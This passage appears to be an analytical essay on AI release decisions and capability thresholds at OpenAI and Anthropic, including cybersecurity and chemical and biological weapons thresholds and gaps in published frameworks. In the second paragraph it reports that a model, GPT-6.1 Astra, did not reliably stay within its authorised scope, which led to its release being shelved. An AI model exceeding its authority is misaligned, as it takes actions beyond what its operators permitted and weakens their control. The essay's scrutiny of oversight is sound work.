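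In August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the next threshold, Critical, in cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* (2026) classed Astra as the company's first model at that level, and OpenAI began releasing it two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers has access to the model's full abilities. In effect, OpenAI released two configured systems built on the same model. A certificate for the public version would depend on how reliably it refuses those requests, and wouldn't cover the testers' version.

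For the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, a single failing was apparently enough to prevent release whatever its other results, as a conjunctive test requires. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, says that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, and that OpenAI dropped the public release planned for October. This problem was not one of the three dangers in the 2025 framework, which suggests that OpenAI uses more dimensions than it has published. Without a published limit, outsiders can't tell how often a model may exceed its authority before OpenAI holds it back, or whether the company would apply the same standard to a model it needed more urgently.

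Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September 2026, contains both kinds of decision for chemical and biological weapons. It treats the lower of two thresholds as reached, so the model needs the corresponding safeguards. It treats the higher threshold as not reached, which is a claim about what the model can't do. The second claim deserves more scrutiny because it depends partly on how Anthropic interprets its own text. The company has said that many models already meet the higher threshold if its wording is read literally.

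Both companies choose their thresholds, interpret the results and profit from the release. Their published lists also leave out most of the harms that concern an ordinary business. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked dangers in 2025 and said it would address persuasion through other policies. A retailer whose support agent runs on an OpenAI model therefore can't infer from a release decision under that framework how often the agent will talk customers out of a refund.
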